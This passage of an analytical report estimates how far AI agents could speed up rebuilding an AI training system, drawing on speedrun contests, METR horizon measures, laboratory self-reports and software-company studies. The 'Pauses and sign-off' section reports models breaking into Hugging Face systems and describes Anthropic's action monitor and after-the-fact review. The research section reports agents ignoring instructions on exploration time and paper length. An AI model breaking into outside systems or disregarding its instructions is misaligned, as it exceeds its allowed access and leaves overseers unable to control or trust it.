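But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes all resembled published ones, such as averaging the weights near the end of training. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest. Giving agents a tool to search for papers didn't help, and they seemed slightly more creative without it.

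One of Kimi K3's experiments shows how a test that takes little compute can mislead an agent. The optimiser Muon uses a polynomial to bring a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions) close to 1. In a numerical simulation, the standard polynomial left them between 0.68 and 1.13, while one that Kimi K3 found left them between 0.999 and 1.001. In training, the new polynomial gave an error of 3.28895, compared with 3.28684 for the standard one. The difference might be noise, but the new polynomial brought no visible benefit.

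A team with a new layer would have to find new learning rates, schedules and optimiser settings, and the speedrun suggests that agents could do much of this at small scale. It is weaker evidence about large models. Prime Intellect isn't strongly confident that methods from the speedrun scale up, although Muon, which came out of the same contest, did. A new learning rule would need more invention than any of these agents showed.

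Results from Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, cited by Prime Intellect, are less encouraging. Agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The tasks and time limits differ too much to compare this result directly with Fable 5's 81.7%.

### What the same progress would cost with people

Prime Intellect's score doesn't account for what the human record cost. In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure that does. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and human engineers would make equal progress. METR expects agents to find cheap improvements quickly and then slow down, while people keep finding more at a steadier rate, so agents would be the better buy only on budgets below the horizon.

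Let A(x) be the percentage by which an agent has cut training time after spending x dollars, and let c be what it costs people to cut it by 1%. The expenditure horizon E is the budget that satisfies

A(E) = E / c

METR applied this to the version of the speedrun that counts seconds. To estimate c, it interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements, which together took 142 hours of work and cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. After including a language model's estimates for the other contributions, METR settled on roughly 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

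METR then gave six models five days and up to $10,000 each, including GPU costs. They started from a March 2026 contest entry with a training time of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. GPT-5.5 had an expenditure horizon of $2,300 and Opus 4.8 had one of $3,300. At $2,500 per 1% reduction in training time, Opus 4.8's horizon corresponds to a cut of about 1.3%. METR estimated that people had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest.

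The dollar figures are very rough. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% cut costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, since its figures leave out the earlier research that contributors drew on and the time they spent on general thinking and brainstorming. GPU time made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents wasted a lot of it.

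The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. A newer model would probably do better, since Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's test. METR's agents also started from code that people had already improved 78 times, so there were few improvements left to find.

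### Anthropic's training-code task

Agents have made much larger gains on code with more room for improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company asks each new version of Claude to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

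The comparison with a person is limited because the human figure stops at 4, so we don't know how long a good engineer would need to reach 52. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. The task is also small. Prime Intellect describes Anthropic's internal test of automated AI research as training a model on a machine without GPUs. Anthropic set the task, built the model being tested and measured the result.

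Still, an inventor's first training script is probably more like Anthropic's starting code than a contest entry that people have spent two years improving. Agents could therefore bring large gains early in a rebuild. A good engineer would find many of the same gains, so the advantage of using agents would be saving days of work.

In another Anthropic experiment, researchers and AI agents worked on training a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. They were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Agents working in parallel closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in compute, but this small-scale result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

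### Research questions without a score

People had defined a score for all of these tasks before the agents started. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions with no predefined score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the kind it is suited to. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate budget for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

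The agents did all the engineering themselves. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired most of the technical faults. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. People had to patch one bug in the scaffold. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

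The research was poor, and the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The experiments were too small and used hand-picked or artificial data, and the conclusions went well beyond the evidence. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such method could work.

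The agents could have other AI systems review their drafts, but this didn't solve the problem. The reviews raised many of the faults that the authors later criticised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper should be, and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This agent did find real data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. The agent's paper had most of the same faults.

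Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. But the faults were serious enough that other graders would probably have rejected the papers too.

Much of a rebuild is engineering, so a team may rarely need an agent to answer an open question like these. The weakness would matter most when a large model trained worse than expected from the small ones, because someone would have to choose experiments to distinguish a bug from a design flaw. An agent that rejects an explanation after one underpowered test could lead the team to spend weeks pursuing the wrong one.

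Anthropic has some evidence that agents are getting better at such choices. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had made a poor choice, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. Several models then suggested a next step, and a Claude model that knew how the session had ended compared each suggestion with the person's choice. It judged the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, to be better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the person had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions to be better only about 20% of the time.

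### From two days of work to several weeks

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how large a job an agent can handle alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, for Claude Mythos Preview. That was at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

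Many jobs in a rebuild take weeks. Suppose one takes an engineer 128 hours, or 16 working days, and can be split into eight 16-hour pieces. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each piece would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right on the first attempt. If a reliable test catches every failure, the agent can repeat each piece until it passes, which would take two attempts on average.

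That assumes the agent can do every piece. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the same holds for the eight pieces, people would have to do two or three of them. The agent could still save a lot of time, but the engineers would have to understand the project well enough to take over.

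The 16-hour figure is out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, it would reach four working weeks in a little over seven months.

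For the update, METR also tested models' judgement by asking them to design new tests of AI ability, but its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning has improved models most where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, as in large training runs.

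Real projects are also messier than METR's main tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In October 2026, agents succeeded on only 35% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task agents can handle in practice, and that the gap is growing. Some of the gap may come from researchers giving better agents harder work. Even so, a rebuild is closer to OpenAI's daily work than to a benchmark, so a one-week horizon probably overstates what an agent could do alone on an unfamiliar training system.

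### Data pipelines and large clusters

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also breaks down its agents' success by type of work, which is more useful for a rebuild than an overall figure. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 35% for launching them and 25% for writing inference and serving code. A Russian news report on the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a rate of 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. Going by these figures, which are OpenAI's own estimates, agents seem much better at monitoring an existing system than at building or starting one.

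Work on data pipelines divides into moving the data and choosing it. Moving it is much like writing kernels, because a program can check that a faster loader still delivers the same tokens as the old one. In METR's speedrun test, GPT-5.5 looked at the timings in its training logs and rewrote the code that prepares data on the CPU for the GPUs. This saved only about 0.4% of the training time, but the contest's maintainer thought it was the best idea in the batch.

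Data choices are harder to score because the team has to train a model to find out whether they were good. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, poor choice of data was one of the main complaints about both papers. They cite the same problem in an AI Village experiment where agents further trained an existing model. The early testers in Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) did find that Astra could label data, train models and keep pipelines busy, but they describe impressions rather than measurements. A rebuild may need little of this work, though, because it can usually reuse existing data.

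Training code for large clusters is a bigger concern, and the speedrun barely tests it. Each training run fits on one machine with eight GPUs, so agents never have to split a model over thousands of chips. The closest they came in METR's test was when GPT-5.5 froze some small parameters for about the last 40 steps so that the GPUs no longer had to exchange updates for them, which saved 0.1 to 0.2%. VibeTensor, the framework that agents wrote at NVIDIA, scaled poorly from one GPU to four.

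Anthropic gives one example of an agent debugging a large system. After a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a short description of the problem. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. This is a single case that the company chose to report, and the training system had worked before the upgrade. A new training system might have no earlier working version to compare against.

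Some faults also rarely appear on a small machine. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure about every four and a half hours, while a machine with eight has one every seven or eight months. An agent that tests its code on the smaller machine would almost never see whether training restarts correctly after a failure. The team can test this by deliberately switching machines off, but it is much harder to imitate the delays and errors that arise when thousands of chips exchange data at once. The last tests therefore need the large cluster, where every failed attempt is expensive.

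## How much project time faster coding saves

Faster coding shortens a project only when something was waiting for the code. In a rebuild, several other things can determine how long the work takes. A large training run takes weeks or months, however quickly the team wrote its software, and the trial runs that come first need scarce chips. People review code changes, and someone has to choose which design, setting or fault to look at next. Some faults appear only on the full cluster.

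Chips for trials may be the tightest of these limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%. If a team has enough chips for twenty trials a week and its engineers can prepare ten, agents that can prepare a hundred would only double the number of trials it runs. Agents also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

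Some ordinary software companies have now used coding agents for long enough that researchers can measure what happened when code became quicker to write.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging adds it to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

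The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it with that of colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Only about 12% came when a developer first adopted a tool, and the rest built up with use. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

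The extra pull requests seem to have contained real work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. But a count of pull requests can't show whether any project finished sooner.

Reviewers couldn't keep up as the company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew to cover 84% of pull requests by the end. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests of similar size.

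The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This is mildly reassuring, but reversals mostly reflect faults that show up quickly. A numerical error that slowly spoils a training run could go unnoticed for much longer.

The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022. In older ones the estimated gain was only 12%, which could easily be noise. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason. A rebuild involves both kinds of code, since the kernels for a new layer are new but the framework and serving engine around them may be many years old.

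### From commits to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code turned into finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone.

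| Activity | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. Their model treats each stage of production as a mix of the output X from the stage before, which AI can increase, and human effort H. In its standard form, the formula for such a mix is

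Y = [a × X^r + (1 − a) × H^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the stage's output, a is the weight on X, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, multiplying X alone by ten raises Y by only 26%, and multiplying it by a million still raises Y by only about 26%.

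Amdahl's law is the same formula with σ set to 0.5, and under it the same tenfold increase would produce a gain of 82%. If the estimate of 0.25 for σ is about right, the human steps limit output even more than Amdahl's law implies, perhaps because people also have to check the extra code.

The 30% figure for releases is still a rough guide to a rebuild. A developer who saves time may start another project or improve an existing one without releasing anything more often. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which makes up most of a rebuild. It found that the number of new apps rose but their total usage didn't, which matters little to an AI company that will use its new training code itself.

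### How far an AI laboratory resembles these companies

He and colleagues studied a company that was unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on spending on the tools. They treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. An AI laboratory might still do better, because it can use its strongest models before anyone else and put other work aside for an urgent project. Programs can also check much of the code in a rebuild against a slow reference implementation, so people may not need to read every line of a kernel.

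In other ways, a laboratory has less to gain from faster coding than a company that sells business software. It may have to wait three weeks for a training run to find out whether a change worked, which such a company doesn't usually have to do. Code that trains a model is also harder to check than a kernel, so it will probably need more human attention.

AI developers still review most of the code they publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Review rates could be quite different for private code, which probably includes most of the work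 on a company's main models.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but that share doesn't measure how quickly the company gets things done. A closer measure is the number of lines the typical engineer merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In the GitHub study, lines of code rose far more than any other measure, which is a good reason to agree.

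Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March 2026 how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A fourfold speedup in every part of a 24-month rebuild would shorten it to six months, but staff would still have to wait for the same training runs.

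Human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed change. In a test on old code, this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Human reviewers had presumably missed all of those bugs.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under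 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into a hierarchy of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and agents did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. People might have rated some tasks differently. The index measures who does the work, so it can't be used as p, the share of project time that agents speed up. Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks without shortening a project, if none of those tasks was delaying the rest of the work.

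According to OpenAI's figures, its agents needed human help with over half of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours. If the same was true in October, when their success rate on such tasks was 35%, they completed fewer than one in five without help.

### Whether faster research feeds on itself

Agents may improve during a rebuild, and they may themselves speed up the research that improves them. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would be strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition is

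R × E × C > 1

R is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so R is set at 1. C measures how much gains in algorithmic efficiency raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. C is estimated at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. E is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

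The estimate of the actual increase starts with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still in doubt. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% a point, the staff would be more than nine times as productive. Even the fourfold gain, which is probably too high, falls short of that, so the loop doesn't seem strong enough yet.

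Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it soon will be. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect of each point to be rising. They note that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never becomes good at choosing research directions, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. It adds that judgement might be another skill that models lack at first and later learn.

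The loop may stay weaker than this suggests. If an improvement needs more training compute to be useful, better ideas alone won't keep progress going. Agents may also run out of easy gains, since no kernel can run faster than the hardware allows. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less where checking takes more, as in designing architectures.

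A rebuild would benefit from better agents even if the loop never became self-sustaining. A team on a two-year project would finish with much stronger models than it started with. The later stages would get most of the benefit, and they include the work that agents currently do worst.

### Pauses and sign-off

Agents can also cause delays. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Faster coding can't make up for time lost while a company is unwilling to restart a training run.

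Routine monitoring takes much less time. At Anthropic, a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. With about 30,000 agents working at any one time, that is roughly one blocked action per agent every six weeks. A second system checks the records afterwards and sends about 50 cases a week to people.

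Requiring a person's approval could slow a project down more. If 100 steps in a rebuild each had to wait half a working day for approval, and none of the waits overlapped, the waits would add 50 working days, or more than two months. A company could reduce this delay by requiring approval only for risky steps, such as giving agents access to the main cluster.

### An estimate for a 24-month rebuild

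To see how these limits combine, suppose a rebuild takes 24 months without agents and its stages run one after another. The split of time between stages is also an assumption. "Integration" includes assembling the parts, building the serving engine and fixing faults that appear only at scale.

| Stage | Months without agents | Cautious speed-up | Months left | Optimistic speed-up | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
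| Kernels | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Training framework | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Data pipeline | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Tuning runs | 4.0 | 1 | 4.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Full-scale run | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Integration | 6.5 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Total | 24.0 | | 17.5 | | 9.0 |

Based on Meta's figures, agents appear to be 6 to 30 times as fast as an engineer at kernel work. The optimistic case assumes a 15-fold speed-up. The cautious case assumes a threefold one, because a new layer needs more checking and has fewer examples to copy. The speed-ups for the framework and data pipeline are based on the software company's gain of about 1.5 times and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

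In the cautious case, chips limit how fast the tuning runs go. In the optimistic case, faster kernels and better-chosen trials halve the time these runs take. The full-scale run takes three months in both cases. For integration, the cautious estimate of the speed-up is the increase in releases on GitHub. The optimistic estimate is a guess, which assumes that agents will do most of the programming but will still have to wait for tests on the cluster.

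Agents save 6.5 months in the cautious case and 15 in the optimistic one. Integration accounts for the largest part of the difference. Raising only its speed-up from 1.3 to 3 cuts the cautious total by 2.8 months. The same change for the tuning runs saves 2.0 months, the framework 1.9, kernels 1.2 and the data pipeline 0.6. In the optimistic case, eliminating the remaining kernel work would save only nine more days.

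The split between stages matters less than these speed-ups. If kernels took three months more and integration three months less, the cautious total would fall by 1.3 months and the optimistic one by 0.8. A failure at full scale that forced the team to repeat the whole run would matter more, adding three months, or a third of the optimistic total.

The estimate depends most on the assumed 24-month timeline, because a company in a hurry could avoid much of the waiting it includes. If such a company could halve the time for every stage except the full-scale run, its rebuild would take 13.5 months without agents. The same agent speed-ups would then cut that to about 10 months in the cautious case and 6 in the optimistic one.
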